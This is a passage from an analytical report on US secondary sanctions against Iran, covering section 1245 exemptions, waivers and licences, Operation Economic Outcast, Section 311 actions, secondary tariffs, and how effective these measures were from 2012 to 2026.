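CISADA lets the Treasury choose between closing a foreign bank's American accounts and restricting them, for instance by forbidding trade finance or capping the size of payments. In July 2012 the Treasury closed the accounts of two banks, Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq. It restored Elaf's access in May 2013 after the bank froze the Iranian accounts it held and cut its other Iranian business, so other banks could see that a bank that changed course might regain access.

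Section 1245 threatened far more trade, since most payments for Iranian oil involved the central bank. If it had applied in full from the start, Washington would have had to cut off leading banks in Japan, India and China or back down. Congress therefore added two conditions. Every 180 days the president had to determine whether other countries were producing enough oil for buyers to manage with less from Iran. A bank was exempt if its home country had significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian crude. The exemption lasted 180 days, and the country had to cut its purchases again to renew it.

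Suppose a country buys 500,000 barrels a day and must cut its purchases by 20% to get each exemption. It may buy 400,000 after the first cut, 320,000 after the second, 256,000 after the third and about 205,000 after the fourth. A buyer that starts at V and cuts by a share r each time is left with V(1 − r)ⁿ after n cuts. Each cut is small enough that a quarrel with Washington is hardly worth it, and each is smaller in barrels than the last. But purchases never reach zero under this formula, so a government that wants to end the trade needs a different final step.

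The exception also gave bankers a reason to lobby their own government for cuts in oil purchases, because a bank could lose its accounts if its country's refiners bought too much Iranian oil. Such lobbying is more useful where the government can direct its refiners.

The act set no percentage. Some senators wanted at least 18%, but the State Department never published a figure, which left it room to be lenient. In March 2012 it exempted Japan and ten European countries; the European Union had already agreed its own embargo. By 28 June, when the penalty for oil payments took effect, 20 economies had exemptions. China received its exemption that day. The flexible standard spared Washington a fight with China, its hardest case, but other buyers could see how flexible the standard was.

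An amendment passed in August 2012 tightened the exception from February 2013. An exempt country had to keep the money it owed Iran in a domestic account, and Iran could generally spend it only on trade with that country. India could keep buying oil, but its payments were closer to store credit with Indian suppliers than to cash. The amendment also defined a significant reduction in purchases as one that moved towards ending them.

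Washington could also pause the required cuts in purchases of Iranian oil without repealing the underlying law. Under an interim nuclear deal that took effect in January 2014, it gave Iran some relief by letting the country's remaining customers keep buying at their current average level.

The Trump administration used the same exception differently after it left the nuclear deal in May 2018. It gave companies 90 or 180 days, depending on the type of business, to wind down their dealings with Iran. It reimposed the oil sanctions on 5 November and exempted eight buyers the same day: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Türkiye, Italy and Greece. Trump said that cutting Iran's exports to zero at once would shock the oil market. Most people called the exemptions waivers, but legally they were significant-reduction exceptions. On 22 April 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that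 he would not renew any of them, and they ended on 2 May.

In the earlier version, a buyer that cut its purchases could expect to keep buying the rest for another 180 days. In 2019 countries lost their exemptions whether or not they had cut, which removed the reward for cutting. The abrupt end did take permitted purchases to zero, a final step missing from the earlier system of repeated cuts. But it also made a similar bargain harder for Washington to offer again, because buyers now know that an administration can end it with ten days' notice.

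### What happens when a waiver runs out

Each statute also lets the executive waive the penalties without any cut in purchases. CISADA requires a waiver to be necessary to the national interest, while IFCA requires it to be vital to national security. A court is unlikely to second-guess either judgement, so the difference in how long a waiver lasts matters more in practice.

A waiver under section 1245 lasts at most 120 days and one under IFCA at most 180, though the president can renew both. If the president does nothing, the sanctions return. The Obama administration used these waivers to deliver relief under the nuclear deal, so the Trump administration had to renew them every few months or break the deal. Trump renewed them in January 2018, said it was the last time, and withdrew from the deal in May. Short waivers maintain the threat of sanctions, but they also make relief less valuable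 to the target, because its customers won't sign a ten-year contract when the waiver could lapse within 120 days.

Under an executive order, the Treasury can achieve the same result with a general licence, a published permission that anyone who meets its terms may use without applying. In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum that opened a path to sanctions relief, and OFAC issued General License X, which temporarily allowed sales of Iranian oil but has since been revoked. As Steptoe points out, OFAC issues general licences at its discretion and can narrow or cancel them with little notice. If OFAC issues another such licence, refiners will probably demand a bigger discount for the risk, or sign only very short contracts.

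### Operation Economic Outcast

The Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August 2026, building it mostly from powers it already had. It added digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping to the sectors covered by Executive Order 13902. IFCA already covered shipping, so adding that sector mainly gives the Treasury a more convenient tool. "Technology" is the broadest of the five, and a foreign software company with an Iranian customer may find it hard to tell whether it operates in that sector or only sells to it.

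OFAC and the State Department also named nearly 60 people, firms and ships that day, but Debevoise judged a week later that Washington had announced only limited new sanctions and was relying on diplomatic pressure and the threat of further sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said every country had "a defined timeline to shut down" the Iranian business that Washington had identified, citing the closure of every Bank Melli branch as an example. He did not publish the countries or the dates. Private deadlines let a government comply without seeming to give in, but banks that don't know the deadline can't plan for it.

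OFAC also suspended five general licences covering family remittances to Iran, study programmes, conferences, sport and academic exchanges. A wind-down licence gave people until 8 September, about two weeks, to finish activities already under way. The suspended licences were exceptions to primary sanctions, so suspending them did little to influence third parties. Debevoise argues that none of them gave the regime meaningful support and that the burden falls on ordinary Iranians, including those who live on money from relatives abroad. Because OFAC suspended the licences instead of revoking them, it can restore them quickly as a concession.

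When the target is a foreign bank, wind-down periods have a different purpose, which is to protect uninvolved customers. On 15 October OFAC listed International Development Bank, an Iraqi bank that it accused of giving Iran access to dollars, and issued a licence the same day for winding down transactions with it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Targets Iranian Financial And Charity Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). Without such a licence, an importer in Basra with money at the bank could have its payments blocked even if it had never dealt with Iran. But a long wind-down period is risky, because it gives the bank's sanctioned customers time to withdraw their money.

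On 5 October OFAC issued an alert to foreign banks that still dealt with sanctioned Iranian banks. According to National Law Review, OFAC told them to end the relationships immediately and warned that it could act against them at any time without notice. The alert was meant to raise p in the compliance inequality. If OFAC had set a deadline, a bank could have kept earning until the day before, but without one it risked being sanctioned each time it handled another payment.

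OFAC's listings in the first six weeks gave a large bank little reason to believe the warning. National Law Review counts nine financial-sector targets listed by 1 October. Seven were subsidiaries, exchange houses, trading firms or digital-asset businesses. The other two were banks, Golden Global in Türkiye and VTB in Russia, and Washington had already frozen VTB's assets in 2022 over Ukraine. No Chinese bank was among the nine. Later rounds had similar targets. On 23 November the Treasury listed more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and staff, according to Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks*. Such listings may raise the cost of moving Iran's money, but a bank in Shanghai can infer very little from them about its own risk of being sanctioned.

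### Cutting off a bank without listing it

The Treasury can also close a foreign bank's dollar accounts under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which lets FinCEN declare the bank a "primary money laundering concern" and order American banks to take special measures against it. The fifth and harshest measure forbids American banks to hold correspondent accounts for the foreign bank. It does not put the foreign bank on the SDN list or freeze its assets.

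On 28 August, according to a summary by Debevoise, FinCEN proposed this measure against the five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank. FinCEN said it had found more than 100 likely front companies for Iranian shadow banking, which had moved about $1.8 billion through the branches between January 2024 and June 2026. The proposed rule would forbid American banks to hold accounts for the branches and require them to take reasonable steps to refuse payments that involve the branches but arrive through another foreign bank's account. Without the second requirement, the branches could send dollars through, for example, a Frankfurt bank that still has an account in New York.

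This choice of target shows how narrowly a drafter can apply the power. An SDN listing of Banque Misr would have frozen the American assets of one of Egypt's largest banks and alarmed everyone who dealt with it. The proposal leaves the parent bank's own dollar accounts alone. A very large bank calls for a smaller, more believable penalty, and cutting off a few branches could be one.

Section 311 is slower on paper than an OFAC listing. The fifth measure requires a published proposal and a comment period, which in this case ran until 1 October. Courts can also review the procedure. In 2015 a federal judge blocked a rule against FBME, a Tanzanian bank that operated mainly in Cyprus, because of flaws in how FinCEN had made it, and FinCEN had to reissue it. This procedure is fairer, but the proposal alone can do most of the damage, and a bank may not survive long enough to benefit from the safeguards.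 After FinCEN proposed the same measure against ABLV, a Latvian bank, in February 2018, depositors withdrew so much money that the European Central Bank declared the bank failing within two weeks.

Washington has a related power under a law on Russian money laundering. On 1 October FinCEN used it to propose a ban on certain transfers involving agents of A7, a Russian-linked payment network that the Treasury says Iran uses to evade sanctions. National Law Review reports that FinCEN traced more than $17 billion through these agents between January 2025 and June 2026. OFAC listed A7 itself as a criminal organisation. The proposal targets companies whose business is disguising forbidden payments as ordinary trade, so a bank that only checks names against the SDN list could miss them.

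### Secondary tariffs

A secondary tariff is an import duty on a country's goods because that country trades with the sanctions target. It can affect a refinery that uses no dollars, but only by putting pressure on the refinery's government. Such a refinery might save $2 billion a year by buying discounted oil. The duty costs the refinery nothing, but it falls on the country's clothing makers, drug companies and other exporters, and on their American customers. The government then has to decide whether the cheaper oil is worth the harm to its exporters and, if it isn't, make the refinery stop buying it.

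India was the main test. In August 2025 the Trump administration put a 25% duty on Indian goods over India's purchases of Russian oil. It lifted the duty on 6 February 2026 because, according to the order quoted in EY (2026), India had committed to stop importing Russian oil directly or indirectly. But India's imports of Russian crude peaked at around 2.7 million barrels a day in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian refiners de-risked in advance, Trump's Russia sanctions waiver a ‘temporary’ relief*. By then war had disrupted oil shipments from the Gulf, and Washington itself had temporarily allowed purchases of Russian oil already at sea, according to CBS News' *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill championed by Lindsey Graham*. Even so, the episode shows the risk of lifting a penalty in exchange for a promise without a way to reimpose the penalty.

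On the day he lifted the Indian duty, Trump also issued an order creating a process for putting tariffs on any country that acquired goods or services from Iran, directly or indirectly. The order set no rate but gave 25% as an example, according to the trade-law blog International Trade Insights. The commerce secretary would establish which countries were trading with Iran, the secretary of state would recommend a response, and the president would decide.

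Both measures relied on IEEPA. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. A White House order that month ended the duties based on the act, including those tied to trade with Russia and Iran. The ruling did not affect the president's express power under IEEPA to freeze property and block transactions, so Executive Order 13902 still stands. But a president who wants secondary tariffs now needs another law, and the existing tariff laws deal with matters such as unfair trade practices and imports of particular products.

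The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act passed the Senate by 86 votes to 11 in August and the House by 262 to 159 in September, according to Kyiv Independent's *Trump signs sweeping Russia sanctions bill into law*, and Trump signed it on 18 September. The act extended the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 to the end of 2031, but its secondary tariffs concern only Russian oil and gas. It required the president to impose duties of up to 100% within 30 days on all goods from the five largest importers of Russian crude oil or natural gas, if they knowingly made new purchases, and from the top five countries facilitating evasion of the sanctions on Russian oil.

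The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) identifies several drafting problems. Read literally, the act gives the president 30 days to impose duties for purchases that can begin only on the thirtieth day, so the two periods overlap by a single day. The act does not explain how a country can "knowingly" buy oil when private refiners do the buying. It also sets no measure for ranking the countries that facilitate evasion and provides for no later review of that list, whereas the US Trade Representative must review the list of importers every 180 days.

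Using a ranking as the threshold causes a further difficulty. If the five largest buyers all halve their purchases, they will probably still be the five largest. The Trade Representative may lower the duty for a country that takes "significant steps" to buy less, but the rate must stay above zero. A country that halves its purchases may still pay something, whereas under section 1245 a sufficient cut gave its banks a full exemption for 180 days. The Graham Act therefore gives a buyer less reason to make a partial cut, unless the cut takes it out of the top five.

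No country has paid these duties so far. IANS's *Trump waives Russia oil tariffs under Graham Act, bringing relief to India* (2026) reported that on 16 October, two days before the deadline, Trump signed an order that set a 100% duty on the countries covered and waived it in section 4. The order also waived most of the act's new sanctions on foreigners. On 20 November, Cassidy Levy Kent's *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia* (2026) still described the measures as suspended.

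Fuel prices were an obvious reason for the waiver. In a Bloomberg report, *Trump waives Russia energy tariffs and sanctions under Graham law*, Diaz noted that American diesel prices were near record highs before the November elections and that Trump had just agreed with Vladimir Putin to bring Russian diesel to market. Washington had also promised China not to raise tariffs before 10 January, according to an Indian trade analyst quoted by Hindustan Times. Without the waiver, India would have been the most prominent remaining target, for buying Russian energy when the United States had itself agreed to buy Russian diesel.

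The threat may have worked before Trump waived it. Industry executives told Hindustan Times that Indian refiners began cutting their Russian purchases while the bill was still in Congress, and that imports fell from the July peak to about 1.8 million barrels a day. The refiners did this even though they expected Washington to find the act hard to enforce. The executives were anonymous, and some fall from a peak is normal. But replacing discounted Russian crude cost the refiners money when oil was expensive, so they seem to have had little reason other than the threat to cut so much.

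They may be slower to move next time. In July the Atlantic Council's *What the latest US sanctions bill means for Russia* warned that the greatest risk might be broad tariffs followed by extensive waivers, which would damage their credibility. The act makes such waivers easy. The president only has to certify that a waiver serves the national interest and report to Congress. To end the secondary tariffs permanently, the president must certify that the country has stopped the conduct and given reliable assurances, then wait 30 days while Congress considers whether to object. The current waiver has no expiry date, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Trump Administration Waives New Russia Sanctions And Tariffs Under Graham Act* (2026) points out, and lasts until the president or the secretary of state decides that further action is necessary. If Congress had copied the 120-day limit from section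 1245, the duties would take effect in mid-February 2027 unless the president signed another waiver.

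## Judging the results on Iran

Secondary sanctions on Iran have lasted long enough and changed often enough that four periods can be compared. Each period can be judged by whether third parties stopped dealing with Iran, whether Iran lost income, and whether its government changed policy, above all on enriching uranium. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while nuclear weapons use about 90%.

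| Period | Iran's crude exports, barrels a day | Main buyers | Nuclear programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–15 | From 2.5 million (2011) to about 1 million (2013) | China, India, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye | Expanded until late 2013, then shrank under the 2015 deal |
| 2018–20 | From 2.8 million (April 2018) to about 200,000 at the lowest | Mostly China by the end | Stayed within the deal until mid-2019, then expanded |
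| 2021–24 | Recovered to about 1.5 million | China, about nine-tenths | Enrichment reached 60% |
| 2025 to December 2026 | Nearly 1.9 million (March 2026), then zero (September 2026) | China, 80–90% | Grew until Israel and the United States bombed the main sites in June 2025 |

*The Effectiveness of Sanctions as a Tool of Coercive Diplomacy* (Fiedler, 2025) gives the export figures for the first two periods. Later figures are estimates by companies such as Kpler and Vortexa, which track tankers by radio signal and satellite. Iran's shippers try to hide what they carry, so the estimates differ. For May 2026, Vortexa estimated exports at 209,000 barrels a day and Kpler at 260,000, according to Gulf News' *Iran oil exports collapse*.

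Estimates also depend on whether trackers count oil when it leaves Iran or when it reaches the buyer. In that same month China imported about 1.1 million barrels a day of Iranian crude, several times what left Iran, because its refiners were buying oil already waiting on tankers at sea. Iran's income can therefore take months to fall after its exports do.

### 2012–15: fewer buyers, then a deal

Third parties complied widely in the first period. The European Union banned Iranian oil from July 2012, and the exemptions under section 1245 gave Asian buyers a reason to keep cutting their purchases. American oil production was growing quickly, which made the cuts easier to bear. Iran's exports fell by about 60% in two years.

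At $100 a barrel, a little below the price at the time, losing 1.5 million barrels a day costs $55 billion a year. Fiedler puts the lost revenue at more than $100 billion, or about two years of losses at that rate. He also reports that the economy shrank by 12.4% in 2012–13, inflation reached 40% and the rial lost half its value against the dollar. Sanctions don't explain all of this, because in late 2010 the government had replaced cheap fuel with cash payments to households, which pushed up prices before the oil sanctions began.

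Iran went on expanding its nuclear programme as its income fell. The number of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, rose from 3,000 in 2006 to 19,000 in 2013, and it was enriching some uranium to 20%. Fiedler takes this as evidence that sanctions can do little to stop a determined government. But a government that expects to negotiate also has a reason to build machines it can trade away later, and Iran gave up most of its centrifuges under the nuclear deal of July 2015. It kept 5,060, limited enrichment to 3.67% and accepted close inspection. The deal lengthened the time Iran would have needed to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

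### What produced the 2015 deal

The case for crediting sanctions rests largely on timing. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 after promising to ease sanctions through talks, and an interim agreement followed in November. Iran's negotiators wanted to regain the oil customers and bank connections that the country had lost to sanctions.

The rival explanation is that Washington moved first. For years it had insisted that Iran stop enriching altogether. In secret talks in Oman in March 2013, three months before Rouhani's election, American officials said they were willing to explore a small enrichment programme under strict limits. Iran had shown interest in such a bargain as early as March 2005, before the UN had imposed any sanctions. It offered Britain, France and Germany a limited programme that would start with about 3,000 centrifuges, fewer than it was allowed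 to keep in 2015. The three countries did not take up the offer, partly because Washington opposed any enrichment in Iran.

Nobody tested Iran's 2005 offer, and the government that made it left office that August. The inspections agreed in 2015 were probably stricter than anything Iran would have accepted in 2005. Still, the offer is hard to reconcile with the claim that only severe sanctions could make Iran accept limits. But the concession on enrichment does not explain why Iran gave up some 14,000 centrifuges it had already built. Iran needed something in return, and sanctions relief was the largest thing on offer. The most plausible reading is that sanctions gave Washington something to trade, but that Iran would not have made a deal without the concession.

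Some accounts also credit UN backing. Russia and China both voted for Security Council Resolution 1929 in June 2010. Its preamble noted a potential link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work, which other governments could use to justify going further than the resolution required. A government that could cite the UN was also less likely to punish its own banks for complying with US sanctions, so q×B in the compliance inequality was small.

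Iran's exports fell even further after 2018 without that backing, so the backing can't have been necessary for reducing them. Its contribution to the deal was more likely diplomatic. All five permanent members of the Security Council were asking Iran to limit its programme, and all five could offer relief, so Iran had no major power to turn to for better terms.

### 2018–20: lower exports and more enrichment

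The Trump administration left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions with much less foreign support. European governments objected, but most of their large companies left Iran anyway. Refiners in Japan, South Korea and India stopped buying Iranian oil once their exemptions ended. Iran's oil exports fell to around 200,000 barrels a day. Fiedler dates this low to April 2019, which looks too early because eight buyers still had American permission until 2 May. Estimates for 2020 vary widely because more of the trade had become secret. The pandemic was also reducing demand for oil worldwide.

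According to Fiedler, Iran's economy shrank by about 10% in 2018–19, while inflation reached 51% and the rial lost 70% of its value. Judged by compliance and lost income, this was the most successful of the four periods before the 2026 blockade.

The renewed US sanctions failed if judged by their effect on Iran's policy. Iran kept to the nuclear deal's limits for a year after the United States withdrew. On 8 May 2019, six days after the last oil exemptions expired, it announced that it would stop observing some of them. By November 2020, Iran held about 12 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

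Supporters of the campaign argue that it ended too soon. Iran was running short of usable foreign currency, and it could hope that the American election in November 2020 would bring relief. Supporters can also point out that Iran's most alarming nuclear steps came later and had other triggers. Its parliament ordered enrichment to 20% in December 2020, days after assassins killed its leading nuclear scientist. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant.

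But the stockpile had been growing since 2019, well before any of those events. Washington was also offering much less than in 2013. Its demands of May 2018 included an end to all enrichment, limits on missiles and the withdrawal of Iranian forces from Syria. The United States had also just abandoned an agreement that inspectors said Iran was keeping. Two cases can't settle the question, and much else had changed between them, but they fit the view that pressure produces a nuclear agreement only when Iran is offered terms it can accept and has some reason to trust.

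Sanctions often fail this test in other cases too. Fiedler cites a study by Hufbauer and colleagues, which found at least modest success in about 34% of 204 cases, and a critique by the political scientist Robert Pape, which put the rate at 5%. Much of the gap comes from disagreement over which successes to credit to sanctions rather than to military force or other causes.

### 2021–24: the Chinese gap

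Iran's oil exports recovered to about 1.5 million barrels a day by 2024, although the main sanctions laws had not changed. The Biden administration enforced them less strictly while it tried to revive the nuclear deal, and oil was expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine. Iran had also found customers who had little to fear from US sanctions.

Most of these were small, privately owned Chinese refineries, known as teapots. Rosenberg (2026) explains in *How China secretly funds Tehran* that China's state oil companies and largest banks have worldwide business to protect, while many of the independents have little exposure to the United States. Iranian oil sold to China in 2025 was often $8 to $10 a barrel cheaper than comparable crude. At a $9 discount, a refinery that takes 100,000 barrels a day saves about $330 million a year. This matches the worked case of the refinery with no dollar business,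 except that the gain is larger.

The discount also costs Iran almost $5 billion a year, at $9 a barrel on 1.5 million barrels a day. Iran has to pay middlemen and shipowners for the extra risk as well. Sanctions in this period worked like a tax, reducing what Iran earned from each barrel without doing much to limit how many it sold.

The refineries still need someone to move their money. For several years Bank of Kunlun, which belongs to the state oil company CNPC, was the main Chinese bank for Iranian business. Kunlun kept handling this business after the Treasury closed its American accounts in 2012. With no dollar accounts left to lose, it had little reason to fear the same threat again, and larger Chinese banks could avoid the risk by leaving Iranian payments to Kunlun.

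Kunlun stopped most of its Iranian business in late 2018, when Washington reimposed the oil sanctions. A likely reason is that its parent had much more to lose abroad than the bank did. Sanctions designers therefore have reason to look at who owns a bank as well as at its accounts.

Since then payments have moved to networks that are harder to identify. FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) uses "shadow banking" to mean the front companies, banks and money exchangers that Iran uses to get around sanctions. One independent refinery, Shandong Shengxing Chemical, sent more than $800 million to an Iranian front company between March 2020 and January 2023. OFAC did not list the refinery until April 2025.

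Fiedler calls Iran's partnership with Russia the most significant development undermining the sanctions. The two countries have linked their payment systems, which he says handled $5.5 billion of trade in 2024, and Russia has bought thousands of Iranian drones. The partnership matters a good deal for military supplies and payments. But Russia also exports oil and competes with Iran to sell to the same Chinese refineries, so it can't replace China as a source of income for Iran.

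Talks on reviving the nuclear deal had failed by late 2022, and Iran kept enriching uranium to 60%. It slowed this enrichment in 2023, around the time Washington agreed to let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. South Korean banks had held that money for years for fear of American penalties. The slowdown ended late that year, but it suggests that offering access to frozen funds can lead to some restraint.

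### Renewed sanctions before the blockade

President Trump restored "maximum pressure" in February 2025. UN sanctions returned that September at the request of Britain, France and Germany, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. The year after February 2025 is the best recent test of what sanctions can do without a blockade, and they did little to reduce Iran's oil sales. Vortexa estimated sales of nearly 1.9 million barrels a day in March 2026, well above the 2024 level.

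The US Energy Information Administration estimated that Iran earned $48 billion from crude and condensate, a very light oil, in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz*. That may be too high, because at $70 a barrel, about the average price of Brent crude that year, Iran would have had to sell almost 1.9 million barrels a day without any discount. But even if the true figure was a quarter lower, Iran still earned $36 billion from a trade that the United States was trying to end.

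Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% rose to 408.6 kg by May 2025. Inspectors count about 42 kg as enough for one bomb if it is enriched further, so Iran had enough for nine. The following month, Israel and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites. The effects of the bombing on the programme can't be credited to sanctions. The bombing also left inspectors unable to check where the 60% uranium was, which made the size of the stockpile harder to judge.

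### Separating sanctions from the war and the blockade

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 13 April the US Navy began stopping ships travelling to and from Iranian ports. It lifted this blockade in June after a preliminary agreement with Tehran and restored it on 14 July when the agreement collapsed, according to World Israel News' *Iran exports $1 billion in petroleum products despite US naval blockade* (2026). These dates make it possible to distinguish the effects of sanctions from those of the war and the blockade.

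| 2026 | Barrels a day | Source of estimate | What was in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Nearly 1.9 million | Vortexa, exports | Sanctions and war |
| April | 1.34 million | Vortexa, exports | Blockade from 13 April |
| May | 209,000 | Vortexa, exports | Blockade all month |
| July | 893,000 | Kpler, loadings | Blockade restored on 14 July |
| 1–17 August | 156,000 | Kpler, loadings | Blockade |
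| September | Zero | Kpler, exports | Blockade and Operation Economic Outcast |

Iran's oil exports stayed high through the first month of the war, fell when the blockade began, recovered when it was lifted and collapsed when it returned. The July and August loadings in Gulf News' *Iran's oil lifeline is choking* had already fallen by more than 80% before the Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August, so the new sanctions can't have caused most of the drop. The recovery in early summer is less clear evidence of the blockade's effect, because Washington also licensed sales of Iranian oil around then.

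Iran can also be compared with its neighbours, because attacks on shipping affected the whole Gulf but the blockade applied only to Iran. In November the other Gulf exporters shipped 14.4 million barrels a day of crude and condensate, 88% of their pre-war level, according to preliminary Vortexa data in Ghaddar and Adomaitis, *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*. If the war alone had cut Iran's exports by a similar proportion, Iran would still have been selling more than 1.6 million barrels a day. The comparison is imperfect, since Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran was one of the parties threatening ships there.

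The figure of zero is also less certain than it looks. MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* found no sign of loading since 17 September among tankers that still broadcast their position, but 22 of the 47 Iran-linked tankers in the Gulf had stopped broadcasting. Satellite images showed no such tanker at Kharg Island's terminals between 18 September and 1 November. Some ships could have loaded between images, though probably not many did.

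Sanctions may have left Iran short of ships, as Gulf News reported in the autumn that it was having trouble finding empty tankers. By November, however, the tankers still broadcasting their positions inside the Gulf had room for nearly 24 million barrels but were not loading because they would have trouble getting past the navy. Claire Jungman of Vortexa said in Shafaq News' *Vortexa* that the blockade had done what years of sanctions could not.

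Sanctions and the blockade can still reinforce each other. Matthew Levitt, a former Treasury official, told the Wall Street Journal that the blockade made the sanctions much more painful. A government that can no longer export crude depends more on money it is owed abroad and on smaller trades, and sanctions restrict both. Iran sold about $1 billion of fuel, cooking gas and other products during the blockade, and more than a third of those cargoes were unloaded in the United Arab Emirates.

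But Iranian traders report that Emirati businesses now avoid them. DW's *Can new US sanctions cripple Iran's shadow economy?* (2026) cites an employee of an Iranian import company whose payments used to go through exchange houses in the Emirates. The employee said that no exchange house would work with the company any more, and that it had laid off more than 70% of its staff in six months. Iran had attacked American allies in the Gulf during those months, so the exchange houses had reasons besides American penalties to turn Iranians away.

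### Hengli and the large Chinese banks

In April 2026 OFAC listed the Dalian refinery of Hengli Petrochemical, which the Treasury accused of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. Hengli was a more ambitious target than the refineries listed earlier. Its parent group reports more than $100 billion in annual revenue, according to Rosenberg, from businesses that include textiles and shipbuilding, so it has customers and suppliers that a typical independent refinery lacks. If Hengli's losses were heavy, other large private refiners would have reason to worry.

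It is too early to judge the effect. China's imports of Iranian oil fell in May to their lowest level since January 2025, but by then the blockade had begun, and independent refiners were also processing less oil because their profit margins were poor. Beijing has since issued an order protecting five refineries from the American measures, which makes it harder for Chinese firms to shun those refineries.

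The refineries' banks are a more promising target, because even a small bank may need dollars for its other customers. Washington sent warning letters to banks in the spring. According to i24NEWS's *'Economic Fury'*, the Treasury said publicly in May that it was ready to sanction foreign banks that supported Iran's trade, including banks connected to China's independent refineries. By mid-August, Reuters reported that the administration was considering sanctions on major Chinese financial institutions.

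When Bessent launched Operation Economic Outcast, he promised to remove from the dollar system "any entity that facilitates money laundering for Iran", but DW pointed out that the first round of targets included no major Chinese bank.

No large Chinese bank appears among the targets reported since then. The October round that targeted Iraq's International Development Bank also covered two Iranian offshore banks and a Cuban one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The November round covered companies and people in Iran, Dubai, Hong Kong and Türkiye, according to Gulf News' *'Buried the head of the snake'*. These lists regularly include Hong Kong companies but not the banks that hold their accounts.

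The September listing of Russia's VTB, which was already under American sanctions, may be an indirect warning to Chinese banks. They handle much of Russia's trade, and VTB has a branch in Shanghai. According to Mondaq's *OFAC Targets Financial And Digital Asset Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast*, OFAC said that foreign banks still dealing with VTB now faced additional risk.

Washington has also tried to find more hidden payments. In September FinCEN offered informants anywhere in the world 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, according to Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026). Better detection does not make Washington more likely to punish a large Chinese bank.

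### FinCEN's estimate of shadow banking

The best official evidence on payments is FinCEN's analysis of 23 November 2026, which put suspected Iranian shadow banking between January 2025 and August 2026 at about $14.7 billion. JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people, entities* reported that the largest route, from banks in China to banks in the United Arab Emirates, carried $2.6 billion. Routes to the Emirates from Singapore and Britain carried a little under $1 billion each.

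The volume fell between January and August 2026, which FinCEN said might indicate a partial disruption of Iran's channels, according to Fakti's *US*. The 4,983 suspicious-activity reports behind the analysis all reached FinCEN before Operation Economic Outcast began, according to L'Identità's *Assedio finanziario all'Iran*, so the decline can't be a result of that campaign. The blockade is an obvious alternative explanation, since Iran had less oil to collect payment for from April onwards.

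Part of the decline may reflect slow reporting. For its earlier study of payments made in 2024, FinCEN used reports that banks filed as late as July 2025. Banks had much less time to report payments made in the summer of 2026, so the last few months would look low even if payments had not fallen.

The total could be too high or too low. FinCEN warns that its data cover only activity that banks noticed and reported. It also warns that a single report can mix legal with illegal business or include payments that were attempted but never completed. Money that passes through two front companies can be counted twice. Payments in yuan that don't pass through an American bank are missing, and those probably include much of what Chinese refineries pay for Iranian oil. FinCEN's total would fall as Iran moves from dollars to yuan, even if Iran's income did not.

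The earlier study found about $9 billion in 2024, or $750 million a month, compared with $735 million a month in the newer analysis. The similarity doesn't show that sanctions had no effect. Minfin's *$14,7 млрд через тіньові фінансові мережі* (2026) cautions against reading the two totals as an annual trend because they cover periods of different lengths. Monthly averages don't remove differences in how FinCEN selected the payments. The earlier study, for example, left out anything below $500,000. The finding that the networks' basic methods did not change significantly during 2026 is more useful, because it suggests that Iran had not been forced to abandon them.

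### Economic pain and Iranian policy in 2026

Iran's economy was in serious trouble by late 2026. Food prices in July were about 128% higher than a year earlier, according to official data cited by DW. The rial fell to a record low of about 2.86 million to the dollar after the November listings. Iran may also have had to cut oil production to around 1.8 million barrels a day, roughly half the pre-war level, because it was running out of storage for unsold oil.

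Most of this burden falls on people with little say over nuclear policy. Alireza Salavati, an economic commentator interviewed by DW, expected sanctions to weaken the middle-income and professional groups that usually support more moderate politics, and called the likely result "corrosive rather than transformative". Analysts cited by the Associated Press thought Iran's long experience of getting around sanctions could delay or prevent the concessions Washington wants.

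The one sign of movement had been a preliminary agreement in June 2026, two months into the blockade, but it lasted only a few weeks. In November Iran demanded an end to hostilities and the blockade, and a waiver of sanctions, in return for reopening the Strait of Hormuz. Sanctions relief therefore still matters to Iran, but it is impossible to tell how much the country would concede for it alone while it is also being bombed and blockaded.

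## Drafting an export rule that reaches foreign-made goods

Drafting an FDPR, the main US tool against Huawei and China's chipmakers, involves different choices from drafting a secondary sanction. The drafter has to decide which American inputs bring a foreign product under the rule, which products are worth controlling, and which buyers or destinations to cover.

The FDPR is a family of rules in one section of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. TIMEWELL (2026), a consultancy, counted 11 in October 2026, and BIS removed one the following month. Several concern Russia, Iran, satellites or military goods. The versions that matter most for chips came out between 2020 and 2024, and each changed what the rule covers.

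### The product test and the scope test

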